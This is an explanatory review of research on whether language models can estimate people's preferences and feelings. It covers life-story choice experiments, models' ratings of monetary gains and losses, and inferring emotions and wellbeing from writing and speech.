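Abdel Haq and colleagues published the model's coefficients only as multiples of the human ones, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose that a 1% higher income makes people 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose a life, and that living 1% longer makes them 0.6 points more likely. Living 1% longer is then worth as much as 3% more income. For someone who would otherwise die at 75, one more year is 1.33% more life, so it is worth about 4% of income. If that person had a household income of $60,000, they would give up about $2,400 a year to live to 76.

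Careless answers don't distort this value much. If a fifth of people choose at random, both coefficients shrink by a fifth and their ratio stays the same.

GPT-5.4's direct answers valued longevity 44% more than people did and avoiding hardship at work 32% less. In the example, those answers imply that the extra year of life is worth about $3,500 a year. A system that relied on this figure would recommend a treatment that added a year of life and cost $3,000 a year, although people's choices imply that the treatment isn't worth the price.

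Neither gap is statistically distinguishable from zero, partly because the estimates are so uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the longevity gap runs from about −2% to +91%. People's responses to good health and year of birth were too noisy for a useful comparison.

The researchers also used people's answers and the model's to estimate a value for each of the 28 stories, apart from the details that varied. These values reflect things like marriage, career and friendships, but 28 stories are too few to separate their effects. The values from GPT-5.4's direct answers accounted for 84% of the variation in the values from people's answers. They also had the right scale, since a story worth an extra 10% of income by people's answers was worth about an extra 10% by the model's.

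GPT-5.4 responded to changes in age at death in the right direction, and 1.84 times as strongly as people did. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" would expect a model to choose whichever story sounds nicer, but that is a poor explanation for this result, because changing an age at death from 73 to 83 hardly affects how a story sounds. It could explain part of the match on the 28 stories, especially since a pleasant tone may sway human readers too.

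Abdel Haq and colleagues test what they call the revelation conjecture, which holds that a suitably prompted language model can reveal people's preferences over important life choices. In its weakest form, the model's estimates only have to be statistically related to people's. In its strongest form, the two have to be equal, apart from sampling error. The weak form is easy to satisfy, since any model that ranks longer and richer lives higher will probably pass. The strong form would make a model useful for setting exchange rates, but the evidence for it depends heavily on the model tested.

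### Older, smaller and reasoning models

The researchers repeated the test with six older or smaller OpenAI models. In the table, a gap of +44% means the model's valuation was 44% higher than people's.

| Model | Matches a person's choice (%) | Majority identified (%) | Longevity gap | Work hardship gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 66 | 86 | +44% | −32% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 68 | 92 | +126% | +75% |
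| GPT-4.1 | 66 | 85 | −31% | −31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63 | 73 | −51% | −45% |
| GPT-4o | 64 | 87 | −5% | +20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63 | 70 | −72% | +34% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 68 | 97 | +42% | +76% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 65 | 91 | +21% | +65% |

The two small models that didn't reason were the worst at identifying the majority choice. Reasoning helped here, and o3 did best. But the models that predicted choices best didn't have the most accurate exchange rates. GPT-4o, one of the oldest models in the test, came closest to people's values for both longevity and work hardship. Only three of the eight rows were within 50% of people's values on both.

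In the invented example, where people would pay $2,400 a year for another year of life, the models' figures would range from about $700 to $5,400. Some of this spread is sampling error, but someone without human data for comparison still couldn't tell which figure to use.

Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws a model's attention to the most striking features of a story. This would help it pick the more popular life, but not help it weigh a few more years against a somewhat lower income, a judgment that may depend more on intuition. No experiment has tested this explanation, but the summaries of GPT-5.4's reasoning are consistent with it. They read like lists of pros and cons, with a stable marriage and good hobbies on one side and a poor childhood on the other.

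GPT-5.4's direct answers also depended on the order of the stories, with a bias about five times as strong as people's and in the opposite direction. The researchers adjusted for this bias in their regressions, but someone asking an assistant a single question can't. In an earlier trial with GPT-4o, swapping the two stories changed its stated probability of choosing one by about 11 points on average when it was at least 80% sure, and by about 28 points when it was less than 60% sure. If the woman with the job offer faces a close decision, the advice she gets could depend on which city she mentions first.

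### The majority and the individual

She also wants to know which life would suit her, but the study measured how well GPT-5.4 estimates what Americans prefer on average. The researchers say they can't establish whether a model can identify a particular person's preferences.

Telling GPT-5.4 each participant's age, gender, marital status and number of children barely changed how well its choices matched the participants' own. The researchers then added each person's answers to eight questions, on topics such as how much they wanted a long life and how willing they were to work extra for more pay. The correlation with people's choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when GPT-5.4 answered directly and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it used reasoning. Many of its choices changed with the added information, but they didn't get much closer to the participants' choices.

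*What Do People Want?* studied 3,358 online workers, who made over a million choices between aspects of wellbeing. Their preferences differed a lot within demographic groups but not between them, which helps explain why the demographic details were so little use. Knowing that the woman is 34 and single would therefore do little to help a model predict how much she values her friends.

A person's earlier choices may be more informative. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues) tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients whose answers were generated from the real choices of people with a history of cancer. The treatments differed in expected survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted about 70% of the others correctly, which is about as accurate as people who make decisions on a patient's behalf. In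 a separate experiment, accuracy was only 53% with five sample choices, barely better than guessing, and 64% with ten. An assistant would therefore need quite a lot of information about a user's past decisions to do much better than guessing.

The life-stories study also covers only one country. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest using models to study populations that are hard to survey, such as communities without internet access. But in the World Values Survey, models' errors were larger in countries with less internet use, so human data would be hardest to get where it was most needed to check the model. How much people value happiness may also differ across cultures. According to *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies tend to have the highest ideal levels of happiness.

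### Preferred lives and happier lives

Participants said which life they would prefer, so a model that predicts their answers has some information about decision utility, the weight that outcomes have in people's choices. Nobody asked participants which life would be happier. Because the characters are fictional, nobody has lived those lives and reported on them, so researchers can't check whether the model's answers are closer to forecasts or to experience.

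Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tested how often people would choose the option they expect to make them happier in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012). They surveyed 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. One question compared a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep a night to a job paying $140,000 with six hours. Most respondents said which job they would choose and which would give them a happier life.

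The two answers matched 83% of the time on average across the scenarios. Where they differed, people usually chose the option with more money. Among the Denver patients, 12% expected to be happier in the job with more sleep but would take the better-paid one, while only 1% expected to be happier in the better-paid job but would turn it down. The same tendency appeared in all seven scenarios that set money against something else.

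One of these scenarios closely resembles the woman's decision, because it is a choice between a higher income and being near friends. In Denver, 64% of people expected to be happier near their friends, but only 52% would choose to live near them. A model trained on the choices would reflect an almost even split, while one trained on the predictions would reflect that nearly two thirds expect to be happier near their friends.

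The gap between choices and predicted happiness was largest for some of the most important decisions. Among the Cornell students who expected a difference in happiness, 35% thought following their interests would make them happier than a more practical career, but said they would choose the practical career. Only 3% did the reverse. When the students chose between an apple and an orange, their choices almost always matched their predictions.

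Asking the same people about both choice and happiness may encourage them to give different answers. When Benjamin and colleagues asked separate groups, the average difference fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points, so about two thirds of it remained. In a later review, *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2020) concluded that people facing real or hypothetical trade-offs do not always choose what they expect to maximise their reported wellbeing, and that the differences are systematic.

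Because people adapt easily to material goods, they probably also overestimate how much happier a higher salary would make them. They then give money even more weight when choosing than when predicting their happiness. For a hedonist, both errors lead people to overvalue money, and a model that reproduced their choices perfectly would reproduce both.

### Is a preferred life a better one?

A desire theorist can reply that there is no error. If the woman prefers the senior post to her friends' company, a model that predicts this correctly has identified the better life for her. *Determinants of Well-Being* describes this preference-based view as standard in welfare economics.

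Benjamin and colleagues' results give this reply some support. When they asked the Cornell students whether any mismatch between their choices and their predicted happiness was a mistake, only 7% said yes. Choices also depended on whether an option would give the students a sense of purpose, control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status, even after the researchers accounted for the students' own predicted happiness. In *What Do People Want?*, respondents gave more weight to their family's wellbeing, financial security and health than to happiness or life satisfaction.

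However, people do tend to choose happiness when told which life has more of it. In *Would you choose to be happy?*, Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017) asked people in Britain and the United States to choose between short descriptions of lives that stated how happy the person was. On average, people preferred happiness to income, career success, education and family, but not to health. They also cared more about feeling good than about being satisfied with their lives. In Abdel Haq and colleagues' stories, readers had to infer each person's happiness from the facts of their life, which is much harder to see than an income in dollars.

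More careful defenders of the preference view count only considered preferences, the ones a person would have after enough thought and with the relevant facts. The survey probably didn't measure these. The typical participant spent 2.2 minutes on each pair, and about a quarter of the repeated choices changed. Averaging over thousands of people removes random errors, but not mistakes that most of them share. If people avoid a life with a chronic illness because they don't realise how well patients adapt, the majority preference contains that mistake, and GPT-5.4 gets credit for predicting it. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be reproducing biases that look like preferences.

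Even a well-informed preference may not be about the person's own life. A mother might take a job she hates to pay for her son's education, know exactly what it will be like, and never regret it. She gets what she wants, but the job doesn't seem to make her own life go better. Since family happiness influenced the students' choices, a model that learns from choices will partly learn what people are willing to sacrifice for others.

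A further problem arises if an AI system makes the decision itself. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky describe Norma, who must divide money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally because she doesn't want to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. Secretly, she wishes somebody else would take over and give her all of it. A model could predict every choice Norma makes and still be wrong about what she would want it to choose for her.

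## Rating how gains and losses of money would feel

Working out a single exchange rate takes thousands of choices between lives. Asking a model to rate how good or bad each outcome would feel takes less work. A system could then add the ratings up or weigh one against another, but only if an outcome gets about the same rating however the question is asked.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested this with small sums of money. Because £10 is exactly ten times £1, it is easy to see how far the ratings stretch or shrink the differences between sums.

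### Three ways of asking

In the main task, the prompt described a random pick between two shapes, one of which would win the model a stated sum and the other nothing. The model then rated how it would feel if it won, from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). Marks and Vollberg used 20 sums from £0.20 to £12, each as a gain and as a loss. A second task replaced the shapes with a trading app, on which the model would see a stock rise or fall by some percentage and then find out that it owned the stock. In both tasks the models also made choices, such as whether to take an even chance of winning £6 or losing £4.

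Developers had trained nine of the ten models to act as assistants. They included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. The tenth, Llama 3.1 405B, was a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The researchers ran each assistant model 30 times per condition and varied what it could see when it gave a rating:

- *Alone:* each outcome had its own prompt.
- *With earlier ratings in view:* the model still rated one outcome at a time, but the prompt included its previous questions and answers.
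- *All together:* a single prompt listed all 40 outcomes.

Psychologists call the first of these separate evaluation and the last joint evaluation. Only two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, completed all three conditions and the stock-trading task, so the evidence on the effects of comparison comes from those two.

### How much better is £10 than £1?

Marks and Vollberg summarised the ratings with a curve for gains and another for losses:

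$$v(x) = \beta_{\text{gain}}\,x^{\rho_{\text{gain}}}, \qquad v(-x) = -\beta_{\text{loss}}\,x^{\rho_{\text{loss}}}$$

Here $x$ is the sum in pounds, $\beta$ is the size of the rating for £1, and $\rho$ controls how quickly the ratings grow with the sum. If $\rho$ is 1, ten times the money gets ten times the rating, and if it is 0, every sum gets the same rating.

A £10 gain therefore gets $10^{\rho}$ times the rating of a £1 gain, which is 1.6 times when $\rho$ is 0.2 and 8.9 times when $\rho$ is 0.95. The two models' values of $\rho$ covered nearly this whole range, depending on the format. The ratings in the table come from the fitted curves.

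| Model | Format | $\rho$ for gains | £1 gain | £10 gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Alone | 0.20 | 18 | 29 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Earlier ratings in view | 0.56 | 11 | 40 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | All together | 0.96 | 5 | 42 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | Alone | 0.16 | 27 | 39 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | Earlier ratings in view | 0.34 | 21 | 46 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | All together | 0.98 | 2 | 15 | 9.5 |

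Suppose a system can give £10 to one person or £1 to each of two people, and chooses the option with the higher total of Kimi's ratings. If Kimi rates each outcome alone, the system chooses the two £1 gifts, which total 37 against 29 for the £10 gift. If Kimi rates all the outcomes together, the system chooses the £10 gift, by 42 to 9.

The flat curve is also easy to exploit. On Kimi's separate ratings, a single payment of £12 scores about 30, while sixty gains of 20p, which also add up to £12, score about 800 in total. Reward models usually score one output at a time, so a reward built from such ratings would reward the system for splitting benefits into many small ones.

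All nine assistant models compressed the differences between outcomes when they rated each one alone, with values of $\rho$ between 0.01 and 0.37. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings rose only from about 24 for winning 20p to about 27 for winning £12. The scale's maximum of 50 probably doesn't explain this small rise, since Claude's ratings were well below it, but Marks and Vollberg didn't test a wider scale.

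The straight lines from joint evaluation aren't obviously better estimates of feeling. In 25 of its 30 runs, GPT-5 nano repeated the amount of money as its rating, giving 12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it. These ratings are perfectly consistent, but they give no information about feelings beyond the amount itself.

Asking for all the ratings in one list might encourage a model to spread them out, but that can't be the whole explanation, because $\rho$ also rose for both models when they gave ratings one at a time with earlier ratings in view. The stock-trading task showed the same pattern, with $\rho$ at 0.26 to 0.43 when each rating was given alone, 0.52 to 0.68 with earlier ratings in view, and 0.98 to 0.99 when all the ratings were given together.

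### Gains rated above losses

When the models rated outcomes alone, they also tended to rate gains more intensely than equal losses, a pattern Marks and Vollberg call silicon gain amplification. Eight of the nine assistant models rated gaining £1 more intensely than losing £1, by 1.2 to 24.3 points. The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses more intensely below about £2 and gains more intensely above that.

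Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap, with an average rating of about 38 for gains of up to £2 and only −26 for losses of £6 or more. On its fitted curves, winning £1 scores 38 and losing £10 scores −30. A system that added up these ratings would accept a 50/50 bet between the two, which loses £4.50 on average. Gemini itself would probably have refused this bet, since it took only 6% of the gambles that were worse on average than the sure option.

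One possible cause of the positive skew is the training that turns a model into an assistant, because raters may prefer cheerful answers. The base model hadn't had this training, yet its curves put winning £5 at 41 and losing £5 at −32, and they were nearly flat, with $\rho$ around 0.07. This training is therefore unlikely to be the only cause. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models picked up the skew from language, since positive words are more common than negative ones.

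They rightly treat the base-model result as preliminary. It comes from a single model, since withdrawn by its provider, and from an earlier version of the prompt that didn't state the odds. Only 62% of the model's runs showed the gap. Nobody has yet checked whether the skew in a model's training text matches the skew in its ratings.

Comparison usually shrank the gap between ratings of gains and losses, but it straightened the curves more consistently. In the stock-trading task, the gap was no longer statistically detectable in either comparative condition. In the gambling task, GPT-5 nano's ratings still favoured small gains when it was shown its earlier ratings, and Kimi rated a £1 loss slightly more intensely than a £1 gain when shown everything together.

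### Loss aversion in choices

People are famous for the opposite bias. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, a loss counts for more than an equal gain:

$$v(x) = x^{\alpha} \ \text{ for gains}, \qquad v(-x) = -\lambda\,x^{\alpha} \ \text{ for losses}$$

The number $\lambda$ measures loss aversion, and a value of 1 means none. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955. If $\alpha$ is 1, someone with that value will turn down an even chance of winning £15 or losing £10, because losing £10 matters as much to them as winning £19.55.

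Most of the models would take that bet. Seven of the nine assistant models had $\lambda$ between 1.03 and 1.19. The other two had values of 0.88 and 1.59, but their choices were hard to interpret. GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles that were worse than the sure option, and no formula fitted Llama 4 Maverick's choices well. Five models followed the average payoff closely, taking at least 94% of the gambles that beat the sure option and at most 10% of those that didn't.

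Loss aversion in models was also weak or erratic in other experiments. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found little of it in a small Qwen model that reasons before answering. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports loss-aversion values above 1 for some models and below 1 for others. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. The leading reasoning models chose almost as if they were calculating the average payoff, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. Conversational models didn't, and their choices changed with the order and wording of the options. None of the leading models chose much like people, and the highest correlation with people's choices was 0.42.

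A model's loss aversion can also depend on the text in its prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, put scientific papers about loss aversion into the prompts of two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. The more loss aversion a paper reported in people, the more the models showed in their choices, even though the papers described it as a bias.

The human benchmark for loss aversion is uncertain. Yechiam and Tarabeih list two lower estimates, 1.31 from 17 studies and 1.07 from a reanalysis of Brown and colleagues' data. For the reanalysis, Yechiam and a colleague kept only lotteries with gains and losses of equal size and in no particular order. If 1.07 is right, the models are close to human. Walasek and Stewart (2014) also produced loss aversion, loss neutrality or the reverse of loss aversion in people just by changing the range of gains and losses they saw.

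### People in the same experiment

Marks and Vollberg modelled the shapes task on an experiment that Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016) reported in *Models of Affective Decision Making*. In that experiment, 56 people in London played for real money, with sums from the same range as in the shapes task. In some rounds the players predicted how they would feel, and in others they said how they felt once they knew the result.

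The players' ratings also flattened as the amounts grew. Their average $\rho$ was 0.51 for predicted feelings and 0.43 for experienced ones, and the second value means that a £10 win felt about 2.7 times as good as a £1 win. The models' ratings were much flatter than the players' when they rated outcomes separately, and much steeper when they rated them jointly. But the players rated outcomes one after another and could remember the earlier ones, so the fairest comparison is with models that rated each outcome with their earlier ratings in context. Those models had $\rho$ values of 0.34 to 0.56, fairly close to the players'.

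The gap between the two human figures is an impact bias that grows with the stakes. On the average curves, people overestimated how good a £1 win would feel by about 5% and a £10 win by about 28%. The gap allows a small test of whether models' ratings are closer to what people predict or to what they feel. The result is unclear, because Kimi's 0.56 is closer to what people predicted and GPT-5 nano's 0.34 is closer to what they felt.

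The bias towards gains looks less human. Charpentier and colleagues found that people felt gains and losses equally strongly, and people usually err in the other direction when they forecast their feelings. In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (2006), people expected losses to affect them more than equal gains, but when they gambled, the losses hurt less than they had predicted. A model that had learned people's forecasts should therefore exaggerate losses.

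Still, people, like the models, weigh gains more heavily than losses when the amounts are small, according to *When Gains Loom Larger Than Losses* (2007), and £12 is small. *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking in Judged Emotions* found that whether gains or losses feel stronger depends on whether the person's starting point was pleasant or painful. The direction of the models' bias therefore has some human precedent, though it is hard to find one for rating a £1 win more intensely than a £10 loss.

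Comparison also seems to affect people differently from the models. *Comparing Gains and Losses* (2010) argues that people's judged feelings show loss aversion when they compare gains with losses on a common scale. In the models, comparison mostly removed a bias towards gains, and only Kimi's joint ratings in the gambling task leaned towards losses.

Charpentier and colleagues found that people's ratings of their feelings about gains and losses predicted their gambles better than the sums of money did. People felt gains and losses equally strongly, but gave more weight to their feelings about losses when they had to weigh one against the other.

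Marks and Vollberg ran the same kind of test on the models, and the ratings generally predicted choices worse than formulas based on money did. Kimi was a partial exception when it could see its earlier ratings. In the gambling task, those ratings predicted choices better than a money-based formula fitted to all the runs at once, but worse than formulas fitted to each run separately, so their apparent advantage may only reflect differences between runs. The ratings' generally weaker predictions don't prove that the models keep separate values for rating and choosing, because a choice always involves a comparison and rating an outcome on its own doesn't.

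These results also bear on whether a welfare-based system should be loss averse on a person's behalf. If gains and losses of a few pounds feel equally strong, a hedonist has no reason to turn down a bet that pays off on average. A desire theorist might still respect a person's refusal to bet if the person would stand by it after thinking it over.

### Which rating should a system use?

The joint ratings may exaggerate how different large and small sums would feel, even though they are consistent and keep the two apart. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that people usually choose by comparing options but then live with only one of them, and that comparison makes differences of degree look more important than they will feel.

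In one study, 249 students imagined selling a book of their own poems and rated their happiness from 1 to 9. One group gave ratings for all four possible sales figures, while each of the other students saw only one.

| Copies sold | Rated together | Rated alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw only one sales figure knew that selling some copies was good and selling none was bad, but they barely distinguished between 80 and 240 copies. The models' ratings changed with the format in much the same way as the students' ratings did.

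In a study of how this affects choice, students in China could write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose to write about a failure and eat the larger chocolate. But among students who were given one option without knowing about the other, those writing about a success were much happier, averaging 2.41 against −0.71 on a scale from −4 to 4. The size of the chocolate made no detectable difference to their happiness.

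The evidence for this bias is mixed. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the studies with 824 people. They replicated the result for the poems, but not the result for reading lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

Hsee and Zhang's opening example is a choice between an interesting job at $60,000 and a tedious one at $70,000. They think people may choose the tedious job even if the interesting one would make them happier. An assistant that rated both options together for the woman with the job offer could also give too much weight to the salary.

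Having the models rate each option alone isn't a safe alternative, because their separate ratings varied even less with the amount won than the feelings people reported after winning. Those people played many rounds, so they could compare each win with others. Without that comparison, their feelings might vary less with the amount, but no one has shown that they would vary as little as Claude's ratings.

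A developer should at least ask in both formats and check whether the implied trade-offs agree. Tying points on the scale to reference outcomes might also help, because a model would then have something to compare with even when it rates one outcome at a time. Marks and Vollberg propose testing such a scale but haven't done so. The problem extends beyond money. Models that learned utilities from ranked pairs of everyday scenarios also learned from comparisons, but then scored one scenario at a time.

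### Whose feelings?

The study's main limitation is that the models answered for themselves. Marks and Vollberg wanted to measure how each model itself maps money to feeling, so the prompts asked how "you" would feel, as the original experiment had asked its human players. They don't take the answers as evidence that models feel anything. They also didn't ask any model to predict how a particular user would feel, and the curves might look quite different if they had.

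A welfare-based system most needs to predict how a gain or loss would feel to a particular person. The trading platform Robinhood already lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them. A 10% fall might make one customer retire slightly later and another miss the rent. A good estimate would have to distinguish these cases, but the prompts in this study contained no information about anyone's savings, income or plans.

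## Inferring feelings from what people write and say

Users describe their lives in their own words, which gives an assistant more information than a sum of money or a survey profile. For example, a customer who might be unable to pay rent because of their losses would probably mention it when asking for help. If a model could infer feelings accurately from what users write, a developer could also use a person's later messages to find out whether earlier advice had helped.

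How accurate models appear at inferring feelings depends on who judges their answers. Suppose the woman with the job offer writes that she is "probably overthinking it". A model and five human readers might all agree that she is a little anxious. But if she has been lying awake from four every morning, they are all wrong about how anxious she is. Agreement with observers shows that a model interprets a text as other people do, but an estimate of wellbeing has to agree with the person who had the experience.

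### Agreement with observers

Models match other people's ratings very well. *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* (Suominen, 2026) compared GPT-4 with 519 people who rated 354 emotional videos and 300 images for 48 emotions and other qualities of feeling. GPT-4 predicted their ratings with high accuracy, and emotions that tended to occur together in people's ratings also did so in GPT-4's.

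GPT-4o's ratings of a set of photographs correlated with people's average ratings at 0.89 for pleasantness and 0.81 for arousal, according to *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025). In *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, the older GPT-3.5 rated how positive or negative people's written answers were, and its scores correlated at 0.96 with those of human raters. Tak and Gratch (2024), in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, found GPT-4 especially accurate at matching what people think others feel in stereotypical situations.

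Observers' judgments provide some evidence about the writer. In the study of written answers, human ratings of the text predicted changes in the writers' depression. But the model's correlation of 0.96 with those ratings shows only that it can replace the raters, not that the raters are accurate.

### Agreement with the writer

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured that accuracy in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*. They had 123 Americans upload 729 of their own social media posts and mark which of 27 emotions each post expressed. Six strangers and five models labelled the same posts. Three of the strangers shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these. The figures below are averages over the emotions.

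| Readers | Writer's emotions they found (%) | Their labels that the writer had chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 50 | 38 |
| Similar strangers | 29 | 38 |
| Different strangers | 24 | 36 |

The models did better than both groups of people, but the writer hadn't chosen about six in ten of the labels they gave. Part of the models' lead may come from the scoring, because Li and colleagues combined each group's answers by majority vote. The models agreed with one another more than the strangers did, so more of their labels would win a majority. Telling the models the writer's demographic details helped only slightly.

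In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on feelings that people had named without a researcher asking. They collected about 33,700 Reddit posts containing phrases such as "I feel scared", hid the emotion word, and had the models fill it in. GPT-4o chose the writer's exact word 31% of the time. Because different words can mean nearly the same thing, they also compared the words' profiles, which record whether people associate a word with each of eight basic emotions and with positive or negative feeling. GPT-4o matched the whole profile 39% of the time, or 44% after seeing four similar posts with their answers.

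This is a harsh test, since one mismatch out of ten counts as a failure. It also partly measures how well a model guesses people's vocabulary. RoBERTa, a far smaller model built to fill in missing words, found the exact word as often as GPT-4o did. Models often confused "thankful" with "grateful", which hardly matters for wellbeing. More seriously, they often wrote "angry" where the writer had put "furious", and "afraid" for "terrified". A system that used these labels to decide who needed help would underestimate the distress of the people who felt worst.

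Shu and colleagues then took 213 posts for which GPT-4o's word and the writer's had different profiles, and asked three experts on emotion which word fitted better, without telling them whose was whose. The majority preferred the model's word in 97 cases and the writer's in 89. The experts often disagreed with one another, and some of the model's words may also have been true, because people can feel more than the one emotion they name. Still, a developer who trained a model on these experts' judgments would reward it slightly more often for disagreeing with the writer than for agreeing.

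These poor results are compatible with GPT-4's success on videos. A frightening video contains most of what its viewers are reacting to, but a post contains only the part of the situation that its writer wrote down.

Averaging also makes a large difference. Suppose that 40% of the variation in people's ratings comes from the photographs and the rest from differences between the people looking at them. A model whose ratings correlate at 0.89 with the average of many viewers would then correlate with any single viewer at only

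$$0.89 \times \sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.56$$

The model would be equally good in both cases, but the average leaves out everything particular to one person.

### Life satisfaction and psychological wellbeing

Models estimate wellbeing much more accurately when people write or speak directly about what the questionnaire measures. In the three studies in *Language-based assessments can predict psychological and subjective well-being*, participants spoke or wrote about their satisfaction with life and their autonomy, and filled in standard questionnaires. GPT-4's estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.75 for life satisfaction and 0.49 for autonomy. For predictions based on BERT, an older and smaller model, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.63 across the two measures. An earlier paper, *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being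 measures*, reported accuracy close to the theoretical limit, which is below 1 because questionnaire answers contain random error.

A model could therefore replace some questionnaires. But people more or less write down how satisfied they are when they have just been asked, unlike users asking for help with a spreadsheet.

Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz (2026) set a harder task in *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs*. During the Covid lockdown, 111 people in Scotland talked for a minute or two about their typical day. They also completed a questionnaire on six parts of psychological wellbeing, such as purpose in life and good relations with others. Total scores could range from 18 to 126. Twelve models estimated the scores from transcripts of the speech.

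Loweimi and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.8, but the rank correlation reached 0.8 only after they dropped the quarter of speakers with the largest errors. They describe the remaining recordings as rich in information, but they selected them by the size of the error, which nobody can know without already having the person's answers. For all the speakers, the best credible correlation was 0.44, from Llama 3.3, whose rank correlation was 0.41.

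Dropping the cases with the largest errors would make even random guesses correlate with people's own scores. Suppose a model's scores are unrelated to people's own, but both follow bell curves with the same average and spread. Removing the quarter of cases with the largest errors then produces a correlation of about 0.46. If the correlation starts at 0.41, the same step raises it to about 0.73, so the selection alone could explain most of the rise to 0.8.

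One model, DeepSeek-Llama, has a higher rank correlation for the full test (0.50), but its published statistics are consistent with just three scores: 53, 90 and 103.

All twelve models underestimated people's wellbeing. The speakers' own scores averaged 91.7, while the models' averages ranged from 53.7 to 86.2. One likely reason is that a short account of a lockdown day contains little evidence of purpose or personal growth, and a model may give lower scores when that evidence is missing. The speakers could draw on their knowledge of the rest of their lives when they filled in the questionnaire.

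A low correlation doesn't always mean that the text is the worse measure. Hobbs and Ong (2023), in *For living well, behaviors and circumstances matter just as much*, analysed answers from 1,044 participants in a long-running American study to the question "What do you do to make life go well?" A language model from 2019 scored whether each answer was about thriving, struggling or suffering. Its scores agreed with research assistants' labels at 0.39, while the assistants agreed with each other at 0.58. The model also tended to treat mentions of religion as signs of trouble, perhaps because people often write about prayer in a crisis. When Hobbs and Ong trained statistical models to predict people's ratings from their answers, the best predictions correlated with life satisfaction at only 0.33.

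Yet the text scores were related to health, wealth and family circumstances nearly as strongly as people's own ratings were, and similarly related to the risk of dying in the following years. The ratings were far more strongly related to self-rated personality than the text scores were. Hobbs and Ong think this is partly because people's habits in using rating scales affect their answers about both personality and wellbeing, but not their writing. If so, those habits may partly explain why a model's estimate differs from someone's rating. The question also limits what the text can reveal, because it asks what people do to make their lives go well, not how well they are going.

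Ordinary social media posts may add little to what a developer already knows about a user. According to *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness with social media*, demographic details predicted people's happiness and sense of meaning as accurately as their posts did.

### Diaries and reports made at the time

The closest test of whether a model has estimated experienced utility is to have people describe what is happening and rate their feelings at the same moment. Questionnaires about life as a whole can't show this.

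Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of inferring feelings from speech, *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*. They collected 12,285 short phone recordings from 934 young adults in the United States, each with the person's rating of their current feelings. They trained statistical models on some participants and tested them on others. The predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.37 for contentment, 0.35 for arousal and 0.24 for sadness. People's words predicted their feelings much better than pitch, loudness and rhythm did, and hiding explicit words such as "happy" from the best text-based models lowered their correlations by only 0.02 to 0.04.

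In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a companion app built on a general-purpose assistant, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For two weeks, 19 people told the app about events in their day and rated their feelings on 9-point scales before and after it offered guidance. Over 1,093 sessions, the model's estimates of how pleasant people felt before the guidance correlated with their own ratings at 0.67 and were off by 1.2 points on average. For arousal, the correlation was only 0.24.

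A simple word-list method reached 0.32 for pleasantness in this study and 0.33 for contentment in Koch and colleagues' study, so the two tasks may be about equally hard. If so, the newer model explains much of the improvement. The newer model also had access to earlier conversations with each user.

The model was worse at estimating changes. People's pleasantness ratings rose by an average of 0.53 points over a session, but the reported errors imply that the model's estimates rose by only 0.18. For arousal, its estimates fell by 0.63 while people's ratings rose by 0.33. It seems to have predicted that its guidance would calm people, but on average they became more energised.

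In interviews, participants also complained most often about how the app judged the intensity of their feelings. One said, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." Another started softening her wording so that the app wouldn't exaggerate her feelings. If many users did this, a model's errors would change the text it uses to infer feelings.

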